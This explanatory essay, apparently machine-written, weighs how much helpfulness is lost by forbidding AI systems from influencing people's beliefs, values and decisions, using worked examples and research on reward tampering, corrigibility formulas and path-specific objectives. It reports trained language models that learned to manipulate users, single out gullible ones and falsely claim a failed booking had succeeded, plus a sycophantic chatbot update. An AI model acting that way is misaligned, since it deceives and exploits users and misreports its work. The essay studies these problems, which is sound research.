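# The helpfulness cost of forbidding AI systems from influencing human beliefs

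## What it means to forbid an AI system from influencing people

AI systems change their users' beliefs, and sometimes their wishes and plans. Users often want this. A pupil wants a tutor to correct mistakes, and a patient wants an adviser to tell them something new. But the ability to influence people also lets a system flatter them, mislead them or wear them down. Some AI safety researchers have therefore considered forbidding systems from influencing people at all, or building them so that they have no incentive to. Either approach makes systems less useful, and how much less depends on exactly what it rules out.

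### Why anyone would want a ban

The worry starts from how developers train these systems. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick what to do in each situation. A *reward* is a score for what it did. *Optimisation* means repeatedly adjusting the policy to raise the score. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes this cycle for its chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely.

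Clicks, watch time and approval are easy to measure, unlike whether a person is better off, but they depend on how the person behaves and what they judge to be good. A policy can therefore raise its score either by serving people as they are or by changing them so that they give higher scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health increases that more than encouraging her every day to eat well, so Alice ends up with a bad diet and is sincerely satisfied.

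Their other example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, it loses 100 points because he is displeased, but seeing it also turns him into someone who likes conspiracy theories, so each later showing gains the system 100 points. The loss and the gain cancel after two showings. From the third onward, the system scores higher by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, so a policy optimised over a long enough run will convert him even if nobody wrote that goal into the reward.

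Alice and Bob are invented, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training a real language model goes the same way. They trained a small model, which already had safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another, it told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. When the researchers made only 2% of the users in the first setting gullible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding more safety training or using a second model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users can't show how common such gullibility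 is among real ones, but the 2% result suggests that a model can learn to target gullible users even when they are rare.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI suspects that this contributed, along with other changes, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Trials before the release had looked good because the people who tried the model liked it. Asking users may therefore not catch the problem, which makes a flat prohibition look more attractive.

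### What else a ban would catch

Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that measures against manipulation will likely also curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. Three hypothetical systems show where these losses might occur.

A tutor teaches fractions to a child who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor's whole job is to change that belief, and nobody disputes the right answer, so this is the clearest case of people paying for influence. An adviser helps a patient choose between two treatments. The right choice depends partly on medical facts and partly on what the patient cares about, and a single sentence may both inform the patient and push them toward one option. The last system is an app that directs two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, where one of them has to wait. Each driver needs to know what the other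 will do, rather than a lesson or new values, and the app can provide that knowledge only by changing what the drivers expect and decide.

### Influence, and compared with what?

*Influence* here means any difference a system makes to what a person believes, wants or decides. This difference is measured against a *baseline*, which is what the person would have believed, wanted or decided if the system had done nothing or had followed some default behaviour, such as giving every patient the same leaflet.

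Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the idea exact, with doing nothing as their baseline. Let θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on stand for the person's state of mind at each step, meaning whatever affects how they judge what the system does. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ the policy of never acting. The system influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

In words, the system influences a person if the chances of their mind taking one course or another are different with the system than without it. Any change counts, whether large or tiny, good or bad. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 2,190 participants in which an AI system argued against conspiracy theories over three turns of conversation. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. By the formula, that is influence just as much as Bob's conversion is. Carroll, Foote and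 colleagues accept that the influence can look desirable if Bob's story is retold with the same numbers and a different subject, so the mathematics alone may not settle whether a given case of influence is desirable.

Choosing the baseline is hard. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) points out that the person's state before the conversation is unsuitable, because people change anyway and many changes are for the better. A news service, for example, changes its readers every day by keeping them informed. The absence of the system is a more natural baseline, but absence can mean several things. For a system that ranks posts, it might mean a random order, the newest posts first, a competitor's ranking or no platform at all, and each could give a different estimate of how much the ranking changed people.

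The baseline is also not always worth protecting. In the bridge example, it is two drivers guessing. Or suppose a swindler is about to talk the patient into buying a worthless cure. The patient would buy it if the adviser stayed silent, so the adviser counts as influencing the patient by giving a warning but not by staying silent.

### Beliefs, values and decisions

A ban could cover any of the three. A ban that protected only values would let the system tell people what is true but forbid it to change what they ultimately want. In 2024 the alignment researcher Max Harms suggested a stopgap along these lines, which would penalise the system for any gap between a person's values and the values that person would have had if the system had done nothing. Steven Byrnes objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that even straightforwardly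 true information can change what a person wants.

Harms answered by distinguishing plans from values. If someone on the way to a shop learns that it is closed and turns round, their beliefs and plans have changed but they still want the same things, and the stopgap allows this. Harms wrote that the system should not tell "intense stories about the suffering of pigs" and thereby change how much the person cares about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

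Harms is right about the shop, but suppose the stories about the pigs are true. The listener learns how some farms keep pigs, starts to object, and stops buying bacon. One true account has changed a belief, then a value, then a decision, and the system could have prevented the later changes only by keeping quiet or by telling the story less vividly. Harms himself worries about an AI that warps someone's values by telling them a series of facts. A ban that covers only values therefore still bans some true statements, and nobody can list them in advance because they depend on the listener.

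### Forbidding the effect or forbidding the incentive

Harms's stopgap is an *effect ban*, a rule that the system must leave people's beliefs, values or decisions as they would be under the baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyzed a strict version, in which the system may pursue the person's satisfaction only if the two sides of the formula above stay equal. In most of the examples they considered, the only optimal policy was to do nothing. They built those examples to expose failures, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but it is unsurprising that a strict ban favors inaction. Harms also called the stopgap a bad choice, because it would discourage a system even from talking about the history of philosophy.

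An *incentive ban* allows a system to affect people but forbids its developers to train or build it to gain from doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes one to protect *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under an effect ban, a news app must leave a voter's opinions where they would have been without it. Under an incentive ban, the app may report a scandal and change the voter's mind, as long as none of its reward comes through that change, which researchers check by tracing paths on a causal diagram. The app can still have side effects on the voter, so the proposal is safe only if those effects are harmless when nothing in the system is steering toward them.

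The same system can be allowed under one of these rules and forbidden under another. A system with no incentive to influence people may still influence many of them by accident, which only the effect ban forbids. If a system has a strong incentive to influence people but is too weak to do so, it breaks only the incentive ban.

The incentive ban is not always the gentler of the two. Byrnes argues that the kind of brain-like AI he studies cannot successfully explain something new and unintuitive unless it is aiming for the listener to understand. If that holds for the tutor, a rule that removes every reward for what the child ends up believing also removes the tutor's incentive to try a second explanation when the first one fails.

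### Forbidding only manipulation

A ban could cover only manipulation and allow other influence, but it would need a definition of manipulation. Philosophers disagree on one. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and others define it as trickery or pressure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four features that a definition for AI systems might draw on, but they do not offer a single definition.

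A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training, as when a recommender can get more engagement from users by making their behaviour more predictable. *Intent* means that the influence comes from something like planning toward an objective. For example, a recommender has intent if it leads viewers into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on one tend to keep watching, but not if it arrives at the same sequence by chance. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, as when a shopper mistakes a ranking designed to sell for a neutral list. *Harm*, on one account, means that the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted, which may well be true of Alice and her diet.

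*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intent from incentive. Intent concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive to control something exists if the best available policies would benefit from controlling it. A badly trained system can have an incentive it never acts on.

A regulator could not yet use the four features as a checklist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a neural network. Covertness looks more promising, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, since someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. Yet people understand so little about how these systems work that much ordinary use might already count as covert. People also disagree about what counts as harm because their values differ. For example, changing the default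 on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, largely because people do not bother to change it back, and this could be called a benefit, a manipulation or both.

Given these difficulties, some writers cautiously count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues offer the counterexample of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. By design, the system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

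The reply also applies to the fractions tutor. It does not apply to the system that converted Bob, which could have found him something to watch without changing his opinions. The treatment adviser is a harder case, since it might still inform the patient without making a recommendation, but the patient may have come for a recommendation. The bridge app helps neither driver if it leaves both their decisions unchanged. Assessing a proposed ban therefore requires finding out which influence a system can give up with little loss of helpfulness and which influence is the service itself.

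## What is lost when a system may not change anyone's decisions

The treatment adviser is the easiest of the three systems to put numbers on. Suppose that treatment A suits the patient with probability 0.7 and treatment B with probability 0.3, that the patient knows nothing more than this, and that the wrong treatment does no good. The adviser names the right treatment 90% of the time, whichever one it is. For 100 such patients, the advice would on average come out like this:

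| | A suits | B suits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends A | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Adviser recommends B | 7 | 27 | 34 |

On their own, all 100 patients pick A and 70 of them are right. If they follow the adviser, 63 + 27 = 90 are right, a gain of 0.20 per patient.

All of this gain comes from the bottom row. The 66 patients who hear "A" would have chosen A anyway. They can now be about 95% sure that A is right (63 out of 66) instead of 70% sure, which may comfort them, but they take the same treatment. Of the 34 who hear "B", 27 switch from the wrong treatment to the right one and 7 switch from right to wrong, a net gain of 20. An effect ban on decisions rules out all of these switches, so the gain drops to zero even though the adviser is as accurate as before.

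The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The general notion is the *value of information*, meaning how much better a person's decisions turn out, on average, with a piece of information than without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it as

v(S) = L₀ − L(S)

Here L₀ is the smallest expected loss a person can achieve when choosing without the information S, and L(S) is the smallest they can achieve after seeing it. If choosing the wrong treatment counts as a loss of 1, then L₀ is 0.3, L(S) is 0.1, and the advice is worth 0.2. The value is never negative, because a person can ignore the information. It is zero when they would make the same choice whatever they heard, and an effect ban on decisions guarantees that they would.

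If the adviser spoke up only when it agreed with the patient, it could give 66 people some peace of mind, but it would still change decisions. Patients who know the rule would infer from silence that the adviser favours B, and would switch. To keep everyone on A, the adviser would also have to stay silent with at least 22 of the 66 patients it agrees with. It would then be silent with 56 patients, 28 who need A and 28 who need B, so its silence would give them no reason to switch.

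A regulator might prefer a cap, under which the adviser may change at most 10% of choices. The adviser could then issue only 10 of its 34 recommendations of B. If it can't tell the better ones from the worse, the gain falls to 10/34 × 0.20, or about 0.06. But suppose 10 of the 34 are certain to be right, all 7 errors are among the other 24, and the adviser can identify the certain ones. Issuing only those gains 0.10, which is half the full value with less than a third of the switches. No adviser could gain more under this cap, since each change can correct at most one patient's choice.

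*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes advisers of roughly this kind, which offer advice only where it adds the most value after allowing for the effort of engaging with it. The design is meant to help experts and their organisations rather than to limit influence, but it would also reduce the helpfulness lost under a cap on influence. It also favours advice that the recipient will find convincing, which is an awkward thing to reward in a system that people suspect of manipulation.

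### Real patients and imperfect advice

These calculations assume a patient who always follows the advice, but real people leave much of its value unused. In one experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI system's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible value of information. People deciding alone captured about 15%, and people who could see the predictions captured about 30%. A patient who switched to B only three times in ten when the adviser recommended it would gain about 0.06, the same as under the 10% cap. The cap would hardly affect this patient, who would switch only about ten times in a hundred anyway.

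Advice can also make decisions worse. Amin and colleagues model people who treat an AI system's recommendation as if it were independent of what they already know. Suppose a test result should move a doctor from even odds to odds of 4 to 1 that a patient is ill. If the system's recommendation is based on the same test and the doctor counts both, the doctor ends up at 16 to 1. When the person and the system share a moderate amount of evidence and the system is weak, this error outweighs the benefit of any new information the system provides, so people decide better without it and a ban would help them.

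Even people who reason perfectly may choose less accurately after hearing advice, because it changes how much more they find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who hears the advice and then decides how much more information is worth gathering. For example, the patient might also be able to take a test that is right 95% of the time, but so unpleasant that it is worth taking only if it raises the chance of the right treatment by at least 20 percentage points. Without the adviser, the patient takes the test, since it raises the chance from 70% to 95%. A patient who hears "B" is already 79% sure, and one who hears "A" is 95% sure, so both skip it. The advice lowers the rate of right choices from 95% to 90%, though the patient may still be glad of it because they avoided the test.

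So the 0.20 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The best real counterpart comes from patient decision aids, which set out the options, give evidence about benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters to them. Most are not AI systems, but they do the adviser's job. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. In the 21 trials that measured it, they were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, a result rated as moderate certainty. Some of that increase may come from people who learned more and kept the same choice, so it isn't a count of changed decisions. The review also found no difference in regret. Still, it is hard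 to see how the match between choices and values could improve this much unless some people chose differently because of the aids.

### Counting people or counting totals

How much benefit a ban loses also depends on how changed decisions are measured. Suppose now that A and B are equally likely to suit the patient, who chooses by tossing a coin. Half of such patients get the right treatment without the adviser and 90% do with it, so the gain is 0.40, twice that in the first example. Yet 50 patients in 100 choose A either way (with the adviser, 45 who need it and 5 who don't). Comparing these totals would show no influence, so a ban on influence measured this way would lose none of the gain.

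The same thing happens if a regulator applies the formula for influence from Carroll and colleagues to decisions alone, because the patient's chance of choosing A is 50% with or without the adviser. Other ways of applying the formula give other answers, because about half of the patients take a different treatment from the one their coin would have given them, and the share choosing A among those who need it rises from 50% to 90%. If the formula covers beliefs, the adviser clearly has influence, because a patient who had no idea is now 90% sure.

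The easier measure takes less work partly because it doesn't detect harm. An adviser that deliberately steered patients to the wrong treatment could reduce the number who choose correctly from 50 to 10, again without changing the totals.

*Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a review of earlier reviews, found that decision aids improved knowledge of the risks and benefits of cancer screening but had no statistically significant effect on how many people went for it (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.13). That total can't show whether the aids moved some people toward screening and others away from it, or changed hardly anyone's mind. An earlier edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reported that aids reduce the number of people who choose discretionary surgery. A ban on changing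 how many people choose an option might therefore allow an aid for screening and forbid one for surgery, although both help patients in the same way.

### When the system can change what a person wants

The patient in these examples always wants to get well. Carroll and colleagues study the harder case, in which a system can change the standard by which people judge it. Developers usually model a person's wishes with a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give each state of mind θ its own reward function R_θ, which is the score a person in that state would give each action the system might take. The system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

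The full payoffs for Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, are these:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Each row covers every occasion, including those when Bob would be the other version of himself. Bob as he is now doesn't want the theories, even at times when he would enjoy them. No policy is best in both rows, and the paper calls such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

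The paper's strict effect ban still adds up the scores as they come in, which on its own would favour converting Bob, but it considers only policies that leave the person's mind on its natural course:

maximise E[ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and π₀ is again the policy of doing nothing. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory always converts him, which always breaks the constraint, so the system can only do nothing.

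That seems right for Bob. But influence can look desirable when his story is retold about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she would be tired. Her numbers are exactly Bob's, so under the ban the trainer doesn't nudge her and she stays on the couch.

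The constrained objective selects inaction in four of the paper's five examples. In the fifth, a feed can show ordinary news or clickbait, and the objective selects the news, which the researchers had taken as the default. This happens because the constraint permits only actions that leave the person's state of mind unchanged, and in these examples only the default does. Such actions may also be rare outside the examples, because θ can include moods as well as values. A system that fixed somebody's printer would probably violate the constraint if the owner's better mood affected how they judged what the system did next.

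Whether the treatment adviser fails depends on what a developer puts into θ. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief should generally not count as a change in what a person wants. On that reading, the patient wants to recover both before and after the advice, so θ doesn't change and the adviser keeps the whole 0.20. But they also point out that current methods for learning rewards from human feedback don't cleanly separate preferences from beliefs, hunger or mood. Suppose a developer learns the reward function by asking patients to rate the two treatments. Patients rate A higher at first, and those who hear "B" then rate B higher. The learned reward function has changed, so the ban forbids the advice.

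Their other proposal gives up on keeping minds where they were. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that some policy could produce

EU_θ(π) is the policy's expected total score under θ. The system must then pick a passing policy for which any other passing policy that scores higher for one version of the person scores lower for another.

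This allows some real influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can talk Taylor into either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. So the system may persuade Taylor to choose either career, and doing nothing is ruled out.

For Bob, though, the answer is again inaction. Over H steps, Bob scores inaction at 10H under his current preferences. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, a −100 replaces a 10, so a policy that does this k times scores 10H − 110k. Even one showing puts a policy below inaction and rules it out, however much Bob would like the result once converted. The same calculation rules out the nudges for Diana, because she scores them below inaction when she is tired.

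Inaction always passes, since it can't be worse than itself, but any version of the person can veto any other option. The rule counts every version that the system *could* bring about, so a more persuasive system faces more possible vetoes. If the system could also turn Taylor into someone who loved being undecided, that Taylor would veto both careers, even if the system never created such a person.

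The treatment adviser passes if patients score recovery, because following its advice scores 0.9 and inaction scores 0.7, whatever the patient currently believes about A and B. If patients score the treatments themselves, a patient who still favours A can veto a recommendation of B. So the rule can preserve all of the adviser's value or none of it, depending on what the developer asked patients to score.

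The unanimity rule can also permit influence that it perhaps shouldn't. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so if the system frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he will drink two. In the paper's results, the rule permits this even though Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries so much. Each version of him compares drinking one unit with drinking two from its own fixed point of view, and none of them scores the change from calm to anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about such changes.

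If inaction is the only option that passes, they suggest, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system at all. The question is reasonable for a feed that can only convert Bob or leave him alone. It is a weaker objection to a personal trainer, since many people hire one precisely because they expect to resist the nudges.

### A price on changing someone's values

Max Harms's 2024 proposal, the source of the stopgap on values, attaches a price to changing a person where the constrained objective has a prohibition. Harms was looking for a formula for *corrigibility*, roughly the property of staying open to correction by the person in charge. The score for a policy π is

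corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

V stands for the person's values, and "sim" measures how similar the probability distributions over those values are under the policy and under inaction. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Empowerment is how much the system adds to the person's power, compared with doing nothing. Power is how much better things go, by the person's own values, when they act on those values than when they act on values drawn at random. Harms gives the example of a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, so her meal is worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from random tastes, it would be worth 13.3, so her power is about 31. If her servants never got an order wrong, her power would be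 about 57. If they read her face and brought her favourite whatever she ordered, her power would be zero, though her meals would be better on average than in the other cases.

The similarity factor is the part that works like a ban. Harms mentions one version, e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To see why Harms worries about conversations on the history of philosophy, suppose that someone is equally likely to end up caring about animals or not, and that such a conversation would make it 70% likely that they do. D is then about 0.08 and the similarity about 0.92. If the person's empowerment stays the same, the conversation lowers the system's score by about 8%. Empowerment would have to rise by about 9% to offset that.

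The penalty may be too small for a change worse than the one in the philosophy example. Because the score multiplies similarity by empowerment, a large enough gain in empowerment can outweigh almost any change in values. Making it 90% likely that the person cares about animals lowers the similarity to about 0.69. If that change also doubled their empowerment, the score would rise by 38%, so by this measure the system should make the change. The similarity factor also has the same weakness as the totals in the coin example. If the odds are even to begin with, a system could make everyone who would have cared about animals not care, and vice versa, without lowering the similarity.

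Harms warned from the start that the formula was "assuredly wrong", and later added that it was "critically flawed". The flaw is in the empowerment half, which defines power as one quantity minus another. A system can increase power by lowering the second quantity, which measures how well things go when a person's actions fit their values. Harms worked out that the system could therefore score well by obeying people whose actions don't fit their values and making the world terrible when they do fit, which in real life they usually do. That makes the score unsuitable for training a system. The flaw would remain even with a perfect measure of similarity, and it is separate from the objections to protecting people's values in this way.

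### Defending people against someone else

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, objected that a system with this score couldn't defend a person against other manipulators. As with the swindler and the worthless cure, the manipulation is part of the baseline, so the system gets a higher similarity factor by letting it happen. Dai thought this might be true even if the person had asked for protection.

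The treatment example shows roughly how much is lost when a similar rule protects decisions. If a seller of treatment B has already talked all 100 patients into choosing it, only 30 have made the right choice. An adviser that merely undid the sales pitch would bring that number back to 70, but it would have to change all 100 decisions. Under the 10% cap, it could help a net 4 patients instead of 40. An effect ban of this kind therefore prevents the most good when somebody else is already manipulating people.

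Harms agreed with Dai and thought the problem was worse. The system couldn't even let the person keep manipulators out with a general tool, such as a fortress it had built. At the extreme, it might manipulate the person on the manipulators' behalf, so that the person ended up with the values the manipulators would have given them.

Harms replied by shrinking the baseline to a single moment, imagining that the system has a tiny chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The comparison is then with what the person would value if the system froze now, rather than if it had never acted. A fortress that the system built yesterday at the person's request would still stand if the system froze today, so using it incurs no penalty.

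Resetting the baseline deals with protection that the system set up earlier. It helps less when the seller is already in the room, because a warning now still makes a difference compared with silence now. It also makes the penalty for slow change very small. Moving the person's chance of caring about animals from 50% to 70% in one step still lowers the score by about 8%, but twenty steps of one percentage point, with a fresh baseline each time, lower it by only about 0.4% in total. A system that optimized only for the present minute would have no reason to plan such a drift, but the penalty would do little to stop an accidental one.

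Harms also replied by distinguishing plans from values and protecting only deep values from influence. The treatment adviser can then do its whole job, as long as the patient simply wants to recover. The adviser can also expose the seller's false claims. The distinction answers Dai as well in cases where the manipulator deceives people about facts.

In many treatment choices, people haven't settled how much they would give up for a few more months of life. Across 55 trials, the decision aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reduced indecision about personal values by about 8 points. The aids may have helped people find out what they already valued, or people may have formed some of those values while using them. A ban on changing deep values would allow the first and penalise the second, and the patient may be unable to say which happened.

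A developer can achieve some of what an effect ban is meant to achieve with a rule about the assistant's conduct. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts 5 points if an assistant directly presses a user to abandon a stated value and 3 for subtler steering, such as counterarguments the user didn't ask for. When the user states a falsehood, the assistant loses 10 points for repeating it as fact and 7 for saying nothing about it. Silence is thus one of the worst responses to a factual error, but it would be the only safe one under an effect ban on beliefs. The deductions depend on what the assistant does, so an honest correction wouldn't lose points if it happened to change what the user cared about.

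A reader of Harms's proposal also suggested giving each request a budget of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" would allow an ordinary amount. Harms liked the idea but imagined a propagandist who pays AI systems to brainwash their users. A system could use its budget for that and still stay within the limit. The 10% cap on changed choices has the same gap, since an adviser could use its ten allowed changes on patients whose original choices were right.

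### Systems that act instead of advising

If an AI adviser may not change what a patient decides, a developer might instead build a system that picks the treatment itself. That system would still be right 90% of the time, exactly as often as a patient who follows the advice. The ban would then not reduce the number of correct treatments, but patients would no longer make the choice. By Harms's measure, they would be in the position of the queen whose servants read her face.

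The model by Amin and colleagues gives this worry some support. They compare a person alone, an AI system alone, and a person with the system's help. When the system's information largely duplicates the person's, double-counting does so much damage that help is never the best arrangement. As the system improves, the best choice jumps from the person alone to the system alone. A ban on advice would force the same jump by ruling out help, even where people would have used it well. They also conclude that if AI systems keep improving and people get no better at using them, full automation eventually becomes the best arrangement in every case they consider. A ban would deprive people of practice that might delay that outcome.

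However, the argument only works if the ban covers advice but not action. A strict effect ban covers both, because a patient who wakes up to find they have had treatment B will believe and decide many things differently from then on. The shift from advice to action also requires a setting in which the system can act without the person's involvement. Doctors can't normally treat a competent adult who hasn't agreed, so in the treatment example most of the usefulness would disappear. There is more room for a system to act alone in shopping, investing and scheduling.

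People may also not want autonomous systems as a substitute for advice. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted AI to leave the decision to the human, which the paper connects with an earlier finding that people prefer algorithms that advise to algorithms that act. For these respondents, a ban that pushed developers toward autonomous systems would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. However, survey answers are only a rough guide to what people would use if advice were no longer available.

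In some cases, neither the person nor the system has enough evidence to make the right decision alone. Amin and colleagues describe a very rare disease for which a clinician's observations and an AI system's analysis are independent evidence. Suppose that 1% of patients have the disease and that treatment makes sense only when the disease is more likely than not. If the clinician's findings multiply the odds by 20, the probability rises to about 17%. Equally strong findings from the system would also raise it to 17% on their own, but the two sets of findings together raise it to about 80%. If the system may not influence the clinician, the patient goes untreated, and letting the system decide on its own evidence doesn't help.

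If both cars in the bridge app example could drive themselves, a system could take them across the bridge without changing what either driver expected, and the drivers would lose little they cared about. In the tutor example, a system that did the child's fractions would get every answer right, but the child would still believe that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5.

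## Removing the incentive to influence instead of the influence

An incentive ban would let the tutor correct the child's mistake, as long as the tutor gained nothing from the child's change of mind. To apply the ban, a developer has to work out whether a system stands to gain from changing people, preferably before training it. Researchers use a kind of diagram to check for this incentive.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

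A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The *decision node* is the choice the system makes, the *utility node* is what its training rewards, and *chance nodes* are everything else that matters. An arrow into the decision node, called an *information link*, marks something the system can observe before it chooses.

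Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a fitness app. The app recommends how many calories to eat (the decision) in order to improve the user's fitness (the utility). The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the app can't observe, so it relies on a step count. The diagram has these arrows:

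activity → step count → recommendation → fitness
activity → fitness

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define a *control incentive*. A system has one over a variable X when changing X is a means to its reward. To make this exact, take a system that follows an optimal policy, and suppose that X alone behaved as if the system had made some other decision d. The system has a control incentive over X if this would change its expected reward, whichever optimal policy it follows:

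E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward, and U_{X_d} is what the total would be if X took the value it would have had under d.

A developer can rule out some control incentives from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Otherwise, either the system can't affect X or affecting X doesn't change the reward. The fitness app can't have a control incentive over the user's activity, because no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity. When a diagram does have such a path, it shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the system has one, and how strong it is, depends on quantities that the diagram leaves out.

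An app that chooses posts to get clicks can have a control incentive over the user's opinions, because the posts affect clicks through those opinions as well as directly. The app might, for instance, stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues remove the path by changing the reward. They reward the app for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The app still benefits from finding posts that the user would like, but not from changing the user. This works only if the model accurately predicts the original user's behaviour. If its training data came from people who had already read hundreds of the app's posts, the reward would again include the effect of those posts. One remedy is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the app offered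 it individually.

### Scoring a system as if nobody had changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this repair into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The method works as follows for a news app that should have no incentive to change voters' politics.

1. Mark the delicate state, here the voter's political beliefs.
2. Choose a default action, such as showing the newest stories first.
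3. For each action the app could take, compute the reward it would earn if the voter's beliefs developed as they would have under the default. Everything else responds to the app's action as usual.
4. Train the app on that number.

If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate state, ordinary training maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], while the new objective is

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Suppose an inflammatory story gets 5 clicks this week and makes the reader more partisan, which leads to 10 clicks next week. A careful report gets 6 clicks this week and leaves the reader's politics unchanged, which leads to 6 clicks next week. Ordinary training favours the inflammatory story by 15 to 12. If training instead calculates next week's clicks with the reader's beliefs held at the default, that week counts as 6 clicks for either story, and the careful report wins by 12 to 11.

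The method needs an estimate of Z_ā, and the paper offers three ways to get one. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a default policy the developers trust. If they can't do that, they can assume a rule for how the delicate state usually drifts, or assume it stays as it is. The estimate must not depend on the action the system is choosing, or the incentive to influence the delicate state returns.

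### A blocked path and a simulated recommender

The paper's first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short route, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
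| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river, took the short way and scored 10. When the researchers marked the person's position as delicate and computed rewards as if the person had stayed on the path, the short way was worth nothing, so the agent took the long way and scored 1.

The agent gave up nine tenths of the available reward, but it could have earned that share only by pushing somebody into a river. When the researchers subtracted 11 points for pushing, the ordinary agent scored −1 and this one still scored 1. In a game this simple, they could have included that penalty in the reward from the start. The method is for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, such as changes to a person's politics.

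In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short way, since the person was no longer blocking it. An incentive ban allows a system to respond to a change it wasn't aiming for, so the news app could serve a reader's new interests after the reader changed their mind.

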